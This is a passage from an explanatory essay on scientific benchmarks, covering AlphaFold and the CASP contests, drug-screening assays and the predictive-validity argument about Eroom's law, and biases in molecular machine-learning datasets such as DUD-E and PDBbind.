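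AlphaFold 2's median GDT-TS in the 2020 round was 92.4. On the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60. Nick Grishin, an assessor, told the other assessors that the unnamed group had either "cheated somehow" or come close to solving the folding problem.

Lupas's group tested AlphaFold 2 on a receptor from a microbe's cell membrane whose structure they had been unable to solve for almost ten years. They had X-ray data but needed a good approximate model to interpret them. AlphaFold 2's model let them solve the structure readily, while the other teams' models were too inaccurate. The receptor was a much better test than another high score, because the group did not already know the structure and the prediction had to be useful for laboratory work.

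Results for the same protein also show how quickly teams converge on whatever scores well. Of the 20 highest-ranking groups, 12 submitted the output of one public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, a few of them after making minor changes.

### What AlphaFold solved

At the end of the 2020 conference, Moult said the problem of predicting structures for single protein chains was largely solved. Lupas and colleagues agreed that it was solved for most proteins, provided the program can draw on databases of sequences and structures and the protein has a fixed shape. Some critics objected that a solution should bring understanding, or that AlphaFold 2 does not work from a single sequence, as Anfinsen's idea implies a solution should. Lupas and colleagues dismissed both objections as semantics.

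Peter Moore and three other structural biologists disagreed in a 2022 letter to *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". Outeiral agrees with them. He thinks AlphaFold solved structure prediction, but that how a chain reaches its final shape is a separate problem. Related sequences don't help with that problem because they contain no information about the order in which a chain folds.

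The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Lupas and colleagues themselves list what AlphaFold 2 does not cover, including the path a protein takes to its shape, how it moves, and how it changes when it meets other molecules. The two sides disagree about whether "the protein folding problem" ever meant only the final shape. The problem is solved in most cases for a biologist who needs that shape, but not for someone studying Alzheimer's disease or cystic fibrosis, in which faulty folding plays a part. The critics are right that "solved" was too broad. But CASP is hardly to blame for neglect of the folding process, since there are very few experiments on it to test a prediction against.

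Researchers also disagree about how much physics AlphaFold has learned. In one experiment that Outeiral describes, researchers altered every residue in the pocket where a protein binds ATP, a small molecule that supplies cells with energy. They first substituted glycine, the smallest amino acid, to remove the side chains that hold ATP in place, and then phenylalanine, a bulky one, to fill the pocket. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, and three similar systems still put ATP in the pocket. They had apparently learned where ATP usually sits in similar proteins without learning what makes it bind there. However, AlphaFold 2 works very well on proteins that people have designed from scratch, which have no evolutionary relatives. Outeiral's explanation is that AlphaFold 2 has learned fairly well which shapes are stable and needs the relatives mainly to narrow the search, which is smaller for designed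 proteins because they fold simply.

AI agents also depend on data about related proteins. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., December 2026) reported that general-purpose coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it.

GDT-TS also doesn't measure how well a model handles disordered regions, the parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. These regions are rarely CASP targets because a target must be a structure that experimenters have solved. ImageNet has a similar bias toward typical photographs. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app*, reports that about 73% of AlphaFold's predictions for the bacterium *E. coli* are high-confidence, compared with only about 36% for human proteins. Confidence and GDT-TS are different measures, but a median GDT-TS of 92.4 could easily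 make AlphaFold seem better at predicting human proteins than it is.

### CASP16: one plateau and several weak spots

In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) summarize the round for the organizers in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

| Category | Result in 2024 |
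|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT-TS of the best models above 90, almost no change since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | Median score for the contacts between chains about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies and similar proteins bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets, even for the strongest group |
| RNA | Almost all models poor unless a related structure was known |
| Drug-like molecules: position | AlphaFold 3's median error just over 1 Å |
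| Drug-like molecules: strength of binding | Rank correlation of 0.42 with experiment |
| Molecules with several shapes | One accurate model of a previously unknown shape among ten targets |

Scores for single proteins have stopped rising, probably because they have reached the limit set by experimental error. The remaining trouble is mostly with large proteins. Of the 21 cases where the best model scored below 90, 18 came from proteins with 500 or more residues.

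Results for complexes improved sharply in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to them. The gain in 2024 was smaller, and some of it may be due to easier targets. Antibody complexes remain difficult because an antibody and its target have not evolved together, so there are no matching mutations to use for prediction. For RNA, the problem is that far fewer structures are available for training than for proteins, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

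AlphaFold 3 beat every participating team at placing drug-like molecules and did far better than AutoDock Vina, a popular older program. Researchers usually count a prediction as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would need about 1 ångström, and roughly half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met that standard. The test was also fairly easy, because drug companies had supplied compounds for well-studied proteins and similar structures were already public. Such overlap tends to inflate scores on datasets of this kind.

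A drug designer mostly wants to know which compounds bind most strongly, and the methods ranked them poorly. The rank correlation of 0.42 is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, this means that a method orders 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the organizers gave the teams the experimental structures and let them try again, the teams did no better. Even a perfect structure was therefore not enough, and years of work on GDT-TS had not brought the field close to this goal. Outeiral gives an example from a real drug program, in which adding one methyl group, a carbon atom with three hydrogens, changed a compound's potency 250-fold. AlphaFold-like systems can't predict how that group changes the way the compound sits in the protein. Physics-based programs can, and they estimate the difference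 in binding fairly well.

Physical methods also returned in other parts of CASP16. The strongest group on antibody complexes combined a traditional docking program, which fits molecules together using physical rules, with several versions of AlphaFold. The best RNA group also used a hybrid. It is unclear how much the traditional parts contributed, but these results are some evidence that the field gave up on physical methods too completely. The loss seems small, since the groups behind these programs had never stopped working on them and could combine them with AlphaFold within a few years.

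Most of the successful methods in 2024 used some version of AlphaFold. The groups that beat it did so only slightly, by using better sequence alignments or generating many more candidate structures.

### CASP17

The organizers responded to what they called a "performance plateau" by changing the test. The main goal of CASP17, in 2026, was to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning had not yet succeeded. Antibody complexes and similar immune complexes got their own category. The organizers stopped testing methods that estimate the accuracy of other groups' single-protein models. Among ordinary proteins, they looked for hard cases, such as very large ones and viral ones with few known relatives. Their call for targets gave the rule of thumb that a structure AlphaFold 3 predicts well is probably too easy for CASP.

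CASP gave up some comparability to keep the test useful, which few benchmarks do. BLEU and ImageNet stayed in use for years after the best systems had outgrown them. Teams seem to have followed CASP's changes. In counts that CASP posted partway through the season, 103 groups had submitted RNA models and 99 had submitted models of single proteins, though RNA had been a trial category four years earlier.

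The results came out around the start of the conference in Rome on November 30, 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), writing for China's Xinhua news agency, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins, for protein complexes overall and for immune complexes. The team was also the best at predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains, which the organizers no longer revealed at the start. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and picks the best of their structures. The rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended, because a team can come first with a score no higher than the winning score in 2024. EnsembleFold's design suggests that the field is still getting more out of existing methods.

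### What biologists did with the structures

Experimenters had solved about 180,000 protein structures before AlphaFold, whose predictions now cover more than 240 million proteins. Kahn reports that more than 3.3 million people have used AlphaFold 2 and that over 40,000 papers cite it, 30% of them on disease. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that an open atlas from another system, ESMFold2, increased the number of predicted structures again in May 2026.

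These figures show how widely biologists use the predictions, but not whether they now study different proteins or ask different questions. To find out, someone would have to compare how research changed after 2021 on proteins that AlphaFold predicts well and on similar proteins that it predicts badly.

AlphaFold has made some questions practical to study. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 and its version for complexes to search 2,812 sets of viral proteins for pairs that bind each other. They found about 8,000 pairs with confident predictions and sorted them into 1,598 types, 471 of which resembled nothing seen in experiments. Nobody could have done this in a laboratory at a reasonable cost. Biologists have also used AlphaFold to help find a protein complex that sperm need to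 fertilize an egg.

Protein design probably changed most. A designer can propose hundreds of new proteins in an afternoon, but making and testing them takes months. AlphaFold can predict within minutes whether each one will fold as intended, so the designer can discard many of the failures before making them. Outeiral says that success rates rose roughly tenfold within months. He also mentions an analysis of contests to design proteins that bind a given target, in which the best predictor of success was similarity to known structures. Designers who use AlphaFold as a filter may therefore be discarding unusual designs that would have worked, and they wouldn't know because nobody makes the rejected proteins.

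### Who pays for the next round

CASP is cheap to run. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, gave it $638,990 in 2024 (NIH, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, 2024). That grant ended on May 31, 2025. In July 2025 *Science* and STAT reported the lapse in funding and a one-time gift from Google DeepMind that helped keep CASP going. DeepMind is the contest's most famous winner, so its gift puts a neutral test in an awkward position, though using independent assessors who see only group numbers is a reasonable safeguard. CASP's website still names an NIH institute as its sponsor, but this may be left over from the old grant.

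In July 2026, Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team* relayed a *Financial Times* report that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold 2, had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. Other members had moved to Google's Gemini models or to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind. DeepMind told Scientific American, for *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, that many of these moves had happened more than a year earlier.

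The break-up did not surprise Moult or Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work on matching mutations helped lay the groundwork for AlphaFold. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Marks asked. A clear target had drawn one of the world's strongest AI laboratories to a problem in biology, and the company had less reason to keep a dedicated team once it had hit that target. The remaining problems, such as predicting how proteins move and how drugs bind to them, are harder to score, and that team no longer works on them. Moult doubts the break-up will do serious harm, because other groups have already rebuilt and extended the software.

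Work on drug binding continues in private companies. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins. The company has raised more than $2.5 billion in just over a year, roughly 4,000 times CASP's last annual grant. It has published little about how the system works, so other groups can't build on it as they built on AlphaFold 2, whose paper came with 60 pages of methods.

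## Drug discovery and the screening assay

Drug companies ranked molecules by how well they act on a protein long before AlphaFold could predict how the two fit together. They do this with an assay, a laboratory test that scores a substance. A screen is one assay run on a large collection of substances.

Most screens start from a target, usually a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. They purify the protein, and robots put a little of it into each well of a plastic plate, along with a different compound from the company's collection. Suppose the target is an enzyme that turns a dim chemical into a glowing one. Wells with no compound glow at 1,000 units, and wells with no enzyme at 100. A well containing one of the compounds glows at 325, so that compound blocks

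$$100 \times \frac{1000 - 325}{1000 - 100} = 75\%$$

of the enzyme's activity. The researchers retest every compound above some threshold and give the best ones to chemists, who make variants that score higher still. The most promising variants, or leads, go on to tests in cells, then in animals and finally in people.

A drug screen has most of the parts of a benchmark, including a fixed task, one scoring rule and a ranking. The ranking stays inside the company, but researchers use it to choose which molecules to work on next. They learn whether a compound helps patients only years later, and only for the few compounds that get that far. Until then, as Scannell and Bosley (2016) point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, researchers check nearly every test against the next test in line. A project whose compounds keep passing looks successful, and so do the people who run it, even if none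 of the tests has much to do with the disease.

The assay also affects which problems researchers take up. *Forward Chemical Genetics in Yeast for Discovery of Chemical Probes Targeting Metabolism* lists three things researchers consider when choosing a target, one of which is whether they can test it in a high-throughput screen. A protein that is important in a disease but hard to screen this way is less likely to be chosen.

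### From rabbits to purified proteins

Early drug hunters tested compounds on whole animals. Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues made about 900 compounds and tested them on rabbits infected with syphilis, according to *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans as a Tool for the Discovery of New Geroprotective Drugs*. Compound 606 became Salvarsan, which doctors began using widely in 1910. Researchers now call this approach phenotypic screening because it looks for a change in the phenotype, the visible state of a cell or animal, without assuming how the drug works. Target-based screening looks only for an effect on one chosen molecule.

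The industry moved to targets from the 1980s, as molecular biology made it possible to identify and produce individual proteins, and the sequencing of the human genome sped up the change. The move made sense because animal tests are slow, need a lot of each compound, and don't show why a compound works or how to improve it. Chemists could also make far more compounds than anyone could test in animals. Scannell and Bosley cite estimates that new methods increased the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

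Nevertheless, the industry's research spending per new drug, adjusted for inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, doubling about every nine years. Most of that money goes to drugs that fail, and a drug that enters clinical trials is more likely to fail now than in the 1970s. Jack Scannell, a former drug-industry analyst, named the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

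### The arithmetic of a better test

Scannell and Bosley base their explanation on predictive validity, the correlation between a test's score and the outcome that ultimately matters, rather than on construct validity. A simple calculation shows why small differences in this correlation are so important.

Let $S$ be a compound's score in the screen and $T$ its true value to patients, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, with correlation $r$, then

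$$T = rS + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. A compound with score $s$ therefore has an expected true value of $rs$. If a company screens $N$ compounds and picks the one with the highest score, that score will on average be $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve, so

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{best}}] = r \, m_N$$

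The expected maximum score grows very slowly with the number of compounds screened, from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean for 1,000 compounds to 3.85 for 10,000 and only 5.30 for 10 million. If a company screens 10,000 compounds with an assay that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true value, it can expect its top scorer to have a true value of 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93. A rival that screens only 1,000 compounds with a correlation of 0.6 can expect 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94, which is slightly better.

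| Correlation | Best of 200 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.65 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 3.18 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 4.24 |

The calculation assumes that both companies draw their compounds independently from the same population, that the correlation is as strong among the highest scorers as among the rest, and that each company takes forward only its top compound. Real screens fit none of these assumptions well. The highest scorers often include compounds that interfere with the assay itself, for example by glowing, so the correlation may be weakest among the compounds companies choose from. Companies also take several hits forward, which gives them more chances to pick a good one.

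Scannell and Bosley calculated the chance that a compound which passes the test would succeed in people, which is closer to what a company cares about. In a follow-up, *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), Scannell, Bosley and colleagues assume that one compound in 1,000 is good enough. If a company screens 10,000 compounds with a test whose results have a correlation of 0.4 with performance in people, its pick has about a 5% chance of being good. Raising the correlation to 0.5 doubles the chance to 10%. Getting the same gain by screening more compounds would take about 40 times as many. Scannell and Bosley repeated their original analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

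The value of a 0.1 increase in correlation depends on the starting point. The University of Oxford's summary of the work, *Better engine, worse compass*, oversimplifies this by quoting Scannell as saying that each 0.1 is worth about a tenfold change in the number of compounds. By the formula above, a company that raises its correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 gains as much as it would by screening four or five times as many compounds. A company that starts at 0.1 could not match the gain from reaching 0.2 even by screening ten billion compounds. Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, find the same pattern for a single trial. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the chance of a profitable drug by 18%, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 raised it by only 1.5%.

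Several weak tests in a row can be less efficient than one good test. In Scannell and Bosley's simulations, where a tenth of all candidates are good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in series, each with a correlation of 0.6, find one for every 70. A second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with results in patients. Agreement between a cell test and a mouse test is therefore weak evidence that either predicts those results well.

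### Why poor tests stay in use

If validity matters this much, a fall in the average validity of the industry's tests could cancel out enormous gains in speed. Scannell and Bosley think this happened for two reasons.

A test that predicts well how drugs will work in people soon leads to good drugs, and then companies have little reason to use it again. Researchers used to test stomach acid drugs on dogs, and the results carried over well to people. Those drugs are now available without a prescription, so nobody needs the dog test anymore. Diseases with poor tests remain uncured, so researchers keep using those tests because they have nothing better.

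The other reason is that companies chose badly. Managers can count the compounds a laboratory tests and report the number to their bosses, but they can only make an educated guess at the validity of a new assay. Companies therefore adopted fast tests on single proteins without noticing how much validity they had given up.

Only the second reason describes the kind of loss a benchmark causes. Running out of the best tests would have caused the same trouble however the industry judged its compounds. According to the University of Oxford's summary, Scannell accepts that nobody yet knows how much each reason contributed to the decline.

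The argument is also partly circular, because people mostly call a test valid in hindsight, on the grounds that it produced good drugs. Scannell and Bosley make a similar complaint about the rival theory that the industry has picked the "low-hanging fruit", which often uses the cost of finding drugs to measure how hard they are to find. The correlation itself is also almost impossible to measure, because companies give only a tiny fraction of compounds to people, and only those that scored well, so nobody learns what the rejected ones would have done.

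Costs rose for other reasons too. Regulators demanded more evidence before and during human trials. A new drug also has to improve on the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics, and this gets harder every year even if the science doesn't change. Predictive validity probably accounts for much of the increase, but the sixty-year trend alone can't show how much.

Drug approvals have risen since about 2010. Scannell and colleagues link this partly to a focus on rare diseases and cancers with a simple genetic cause, which laboratories can reproduce more faithfully. That fits the theory, although diseases with a single cause may also just be easier to treat.

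### Where new drugs came from

Target-based screening seems to be better at improving on a known idea than at finding a new one. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022), in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery*, trace the revival of phenotypic screening to a surprising count from 2011. Between 1999 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 75 first-in-class drugs, meaning drugs that work in a new way, and 50 of them were small molecules. Phenotypic screening had found 28 of the 50 and target-based screening 17, although the industry was concentrating on targets at the time. Among 164 drugs that followed an existing mechanism, 83 came from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic screening.

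A later count by researchers at the drug company Novartis gave the opposite result. Of 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013, it attributed 78, or 69%, to target-based approaches. The total included 33 biologics, mostly antibodies and other proteins, which companies nearly always design against a known target. The Novartis group also used a stricter definition of phenotypic screening. Of 33 drugs found without a target in mind, it counted only eight as products of a phenotypic screen, because the other 25 came from work on compounds whose effects were already known.

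Timing explains part of the difference. The median first-in-class drug took 20 years or more to get from an idea to approval, and all but four of the 33 originated before 1985. Many of the drugs approved around 2000 therefore came from older methods. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and judged the target-based approach inefficient. Technology Networks' *Rethinking Target-Based Drug Discovery* puts the target-based share found by the review at roughly 9% of approved small-molecule drugs. But a low share is unsurprising, because for most of those 150 years nobody could have screened against a purified protein.

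These counts leave out failures, so they can't show which approach produces more drugs for the money. A method that produced 28 drugs from 100 projects would look the same as one that produced 28 from 3,000. The counts do show that phenotypic methods kept finding new kinds of drugs while most of the industry was focused elsewhere, which is a reason to think companies dropped them too quickly.

Phenotypic screening has since had some impressive successes. Screens on cells led to ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis and to risdiplam, which the FDA approved for spinal muscular atrophy in 2020. Risdiplam changes how cells process the RNA copy of a gene, and nobody would have chosen its binding site as a target because nobody knew it could be one. But Vincent and colleagues caution that many of the older successes came from tests on animals or lucky observations in patients, not from planned screens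 on cells.

### Antibacterials

Antibacterial research is the best case for Scannell's thesis. Most of today's antibiotics date from the 1940s to the 1960s, when researchers tested extracts from soil microbes to see whether they stopped bacteria from growing. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) explains that by the 1990s this method kept turning up known compounds. After scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, companies saw that they could instead look for genes that bacteria need to survive and screen for compounds that block the proteins those genes encode.

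*Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline searched for new antibiotics for seven years, evaluating more than 300 genes and running 70 high-throughput screens of up to half a million compounds each. The work produced five leads and no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. Another 34 companies ran more than 125 screens on 60 targets without finding a credible candidate.

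Scannell and colleagues contrast this with Gerhard Domagk, who found the first sulfa drug in 1932 by testing probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice. A small screen can outperform a much larger one if its test is more predictive. The best of 200 compounds from a test with a correlation of 0.8 has an expected value of 2.20, against 1.06 for the best of 10 million from a test with a correlation of 0.2. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Domagk's dye did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because it works only after the body has converted it into another substance. A screen on a purified protein would have missed it too.

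The most likely weakness of the protein screens is that they don't test whether a compound can get past the barriers that keep chemicals out of bacteria and the pumps that expel them. A compound can block a purified enzyme perfectly but never reach that enzyme inside a living cell.

There are several other explanations. GSK's collection contained mostly compounds unsuited to killing bacteria. Domagk needed a drug against only a few kinds of bacteria, while GSK wanted one that worked against many. *Multi-targeting by monotherapeutic antibacterials* argues that successful antibiotics act on several enzymes at once, or on structures determined by several genes, and that bacteria quickly become resistant to most drugs that block a single enzyme. If so, the screens were looking for the wrong kind of drug. This supports the complaint about single-protein assays, but for a different reason.

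Pfizer's results fit the thesis less well. In slides for a talk, Vallance (2014), then GSK's head of research, reports that Pfizer ran 62 screens with a mixture of enzymes and whole bacterial cells. It got four leads, a success rate of 6.5%, compared with 7% at GSK and an average of about 80% for all diseases. If purified proteins were the only problem, the mixture should have done better. Pompliano (2007), in *Antibacterial discovery*, blames a shortage of suitable lead molecules rather than of targets.

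It is also unclear what GSK should have done instead, since the older method had largely stopped yielding new classes of antibiotics. The clearest loss is the time dozens of companies spent separately learning that the same approach didn't work. Researchers have since gone back to screening on live bacteria, using methods that also show early on how a compound works.

### Cancer

In 1955 the US National Cancer Institute began routinely screening compounds on two lines of mouse leukemia cells. In 1985 it started to replace them with a panel of 60 human cancer cell lines.

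The mouse tests favored drugs that kill fast-growing cells. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, and the drugs from this research cured many patients with childhood leukemia, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer. Some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double, and the drugs did little for most patients with advanced slow-growing cancers. According to Scannell and colleagues, researchers had known since the 1960s that a cancer's growth rate predicts how well it responds.

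The new panel fixed one obvious fault by using human cells from many kinds of tumor, but they were still cells that grow quickly in a dish. The cells within each line are nearly identical, whereas an advanced tumor is a mixture of cells with different mutations, and some of those cells survive almost any drug. Researchers showed the importance of this variation in 2010, using mice whose tumors shrank when a cancer-causing gene was switched off. When they gave the tumors unstable chromosomes, as many human tumors have, most of the benefit of switching off the gene disappeared.

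Between 2000 and 2015, cancer drugs failed in clinical trials more often than drugs for any other major disease area. Poor tests are only one possible reason. Because cancer patients are so ill, regulators let companies start trials with relatively little evidence from animals, which will lead to more failures later. Cancer may also be harder to treat than most diseases. And the panel of cell lines proved useful for more than ranking compounds, because the pattern of which lines a compound kills gives clues to how it works.

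The institute had no better test in 1955 or 1985. Even now, slices of living human tumor survive only briefly in the laboratory. Most of the harm therefore came from reading too much into the score and assuming that a drug that killed cells in a dish would probably help most patients.

Immunotherapy is the most likely example of a real loss. Drugs that help the immune system attack tumors have become a major part of cancer treatment, and Scannell and colleagues write that the success of these drugs owes little to the mainstream discovery methods of the time. A dish of cancer cells contains no immune system, and researchers usually put human tumors into mice without a working one, so that the mice won't reject them. A drug that works through the immune system would therefore have scored nothing in these tests. Many early immune treatments also disappointed in patients, so low scores were not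 the only obstacle.

### Antidepressants and the swim test

In the forced swim test, which dates from 1977, a researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water it can't escape and times how long it floats without moving. Animals given an antidepressant usually struggle for longer. The test takes minutes and costs very little, so laboratories have used it widely to screen for new antidepressants.

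The swim test's designers checked it against drugs already known to work, which is also its main weakness. A compound that resembles existing antidepressants should do well, but one that relieves depression in a new way may not. The timing also raises doubts, because the drugs change the animals' behavior within about a day but can take up to eight weeks to help a patient. Scannell and colleagues cite the swim test as an example of a mediocre one, better than the mice used to study advanced Alzheimer's disease but worse than the rats used for blood pressure drugs.

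Scannell and Singh state in *The predictive validity crisis* (2025) that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Scannell considers people a pretty good model of how other people will respond.

This does not prove that the swim test caused a loss. The first antidepressants date from the 1950s, before the test existed, and stricter ethical rules would have ended that kind of experiment anyway. The test can also detect drugs that work by new mechanisms. In 1990 researchers reported that compounds that block the NMDA receptor, a protein that responds to the brain chemical glutamate, did well in the swim test. No one followed this up in patients until ten years later, when a small trial found that ketamine, which blocks the same receptor, quickly relieves depression.

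Clinical trials of antidepressants are unusually noisy. Many patients improve on a placebo and many others drop out, so an effective drug can fail. Even an excellent animal test would correlate only moderately with their results.

### Choosing better tests

Testing drugs in whole animals does not guarantee valid results. By 2007 researchers had tested at least 883 drugs for stroke in animals and found some sign of benefit, and had tried 97 of them in people. Only two clearly worked, aspirin and a drug that dissolves clots. In 19 animal studies of tirilazad, one of the drugs that failed, researchers typically gave it ten minutes after the stroke, while patients in the human trials typically received it after five hours.

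A test can be useful without being lifelike. For years nobody could grow the hepatitis C virus reliably in the laboratory. In 1999 researchers built a replicon, a shortened version of the virus that copies itself inside cells but lacks the genes for its outer structure. It was less realistic than the whole virus but far more consistent, and it reproduced the copying process that drugs needed to stop. Screens based on it helped produce the drug combinations that now clear the virus in more than 90% of patients.

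Scannell and colleagues therefore want companies to examine each test before relying on it. Reviewers would ask how well the test reproduces the disease, whether its doses and measurements match those of a clinical trial, how carefully researchers carry it out, and for which patients its results should hold. They would then estimate the correlation with a margin of error, such as 0.7 with a range of 0.4 to 0.8. For Alzheimer's disease, an expert would need several weeks to set up the criteria and a week or two for each animal model. This costs little compared with a clinical trial, but companies rarely do anything like it. Of 28 documents that companies had prepared for first trials in people, fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none discussed an alternative.

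Another recommendation is to check a test by seeing whether it correctly ranks drugs whose results in patients are known. But this works best for diseases that already have many drugs, where companies least need a new test. For Alzheimer's disease, reviewers would have to rely mostly on judgment.

Companies also have little incentive to invent tests. A company can patent a new molecule, but a good test soon helps its competitors as well. Scannell and colleagues suggest that groups of companies share the cost. Scannell has an interest here, since he sells consulting services to firms that commercialize such tests.

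One program they praise shows the appeal and the limits of the approach. The US National Institute of Mental Health chose a single symptom, the inability to feel pleasure, and a measure that works directly in people, the brain's response to the prospect of winning money. In a trial with about 90 patients, an experimental drug moved this response toward normal. The result encouraged Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, to test the drug, later named aticaprant, against major depression. Johnson & Johnson stopped the final-stage trials in March 2025 because the drug didn't work well enough, which shows that a measure taken in people can still be a poor guide to whether they will feel better.

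Governments are now pushing companies away from animal tests, partly for ethical reasons. A US law of December 2022 removed the requirement to test a drug on animals before people, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs in favor of computer models and human cells. These changes mostly concern safety, where the replacements are easiest to check. For example, an industry group working on miniature livers grown from human cells has specified how much of certain proteins the cells should make. It has also listed pairs of similar drugs, one toxic to the liver and one less so, that a good test should tell apart.

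The cancer panel showed that human cells are not automatically better than mice for judging whether a drug works. Computer models have the same problem if they learn from poor assays. Scannell and Singh write that some of the first AI drug companies picked assays that suited machine learning but represented the disease poorly, and so produced false leads faster.

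## Machine-learning benchmarks for drug molecules

If chemists could predict an assay's result, they would not have to run the assay or even make the compound. Machine-learning researchers have worked on such predictions for years, mostly with benchmarks built from assay results and crystal structures that others had published. A model's score measures how well it predicts assay results, which are only a stand-in for what a compound does in patients.

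Suppose a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with an assay's results, and those results have a correlation of 0.5 with benefit to patients. If the predictions relate to patient benefit only through the assay, the two correlations multiply, so the predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with patient benefit. Improving the model's 0.8 to 0.9 would be a big advance on a leaderboard, but it would raise the correlation with patient benefit only to 0.45, and even a model that predicted the assay perfectly would reach just 0.5.

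### Three widely used datasets

| Dataset | What the model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| MoleculeNet | A molecule | A property, such as how well it dissolves in water |
| DUD-E | A protein and a molecule | Whether the molecule binds to the protein |
| PDBbind | The structure of a molecule attached to a protein | How tightly the molecule binds |

In 2017, a Stanford group released MoleculeNet, a collection of 16 datasets. It contains about 700,000 compounds, according to the 2021 review *Deep Learning in Virtual Screening*. The group's paper, *MoleculeNet*, argues that the lack of a standard benchmark had held the field back, because researchers tested most new algorithms on different data.

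DUD-E tests virtual screening, in which a program picks the molecules in a large collection that are most worth testing in a laboratory. For each of 102 proteins, DUD-E has molecules that bind (actives) and about 50 decoys per active. A decoy resembles an active in simple properties, such as weight, but has a different structure and is presumed not to bind. The usual metric is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen active ranks above a randomly chosen decoy, so guessing scores 0.5.

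PDBbind's 2020 release has 19,443 crystal structures of a small molecule, or ligand, attached to a protein, each with a published measurement of binding strength. Researchers express this strength on a logarithmic scale called pK, where one extra point means the ligand binds ten times as tightly. They usually test models on CASF-2016, a set of 285 protein-ligand complexes from PDBbind.

### Deleting the protein

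By the late 2010s, neural networks had AUCs above 0.9 on many DUD-E proteins. Their input was the three-dimensional structure of each molecule placed in the protein, and researchers hoped the networks had learned how the two fit together. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained one network per protein, then trained a second set with each protein replaced by a single dummy atom. The average AUC was 0.98 for both sets. It was also 0.98 when they tested the first set with the proteins removed.

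One way the networks could succeed without the protein was by recognizing molecules similar to those in the training set. Chemists make compounds in series, so the molecules that bind a given protein are often variants of one another, and a binding molecule in the test set usually has a close relative in the training set. A simple program that looked up the most similar training molecules, usually just one or two, had an AUC above 0.9 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

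The decoys were also recognizable as a group. *Decoys Selection in Benchmarking Datasets* explains that DUD-E replaced an older set, DUD, in which some decoys turned out to bind. To prevent this, DUD-E's creators discarded the 75% of candidate decoys most similar to each active. This made decoys look different from actives in general. A network trained on molecules for HIV integrase, a viral protein, separated the actives from the decoys of COMT, an unrelated enzyme, with an AUC of 0.998. When Chen and colleagues used molecules that bind other proteins as decoys, the average AUC for networks tested on a protein with a different function fell from 0.618 to 0.500, equivalent to random guessing.

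These shortcuts matter much less for a program that has not trained on DUD-E. Chen and colleagues tested Gnina and Pafnucy, two networks trained on PDBbind, and found average AUCs of 0.709 and 0.632. AutoDock Vina, the older docking program, averaged 0.725.

### How leakage works in PDBbind

Leakage in PDBbind is harder to notice because none of the test complexes is in the training data. But the training data does contain all the test proteins and a third of the test ligands, according to *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions*.

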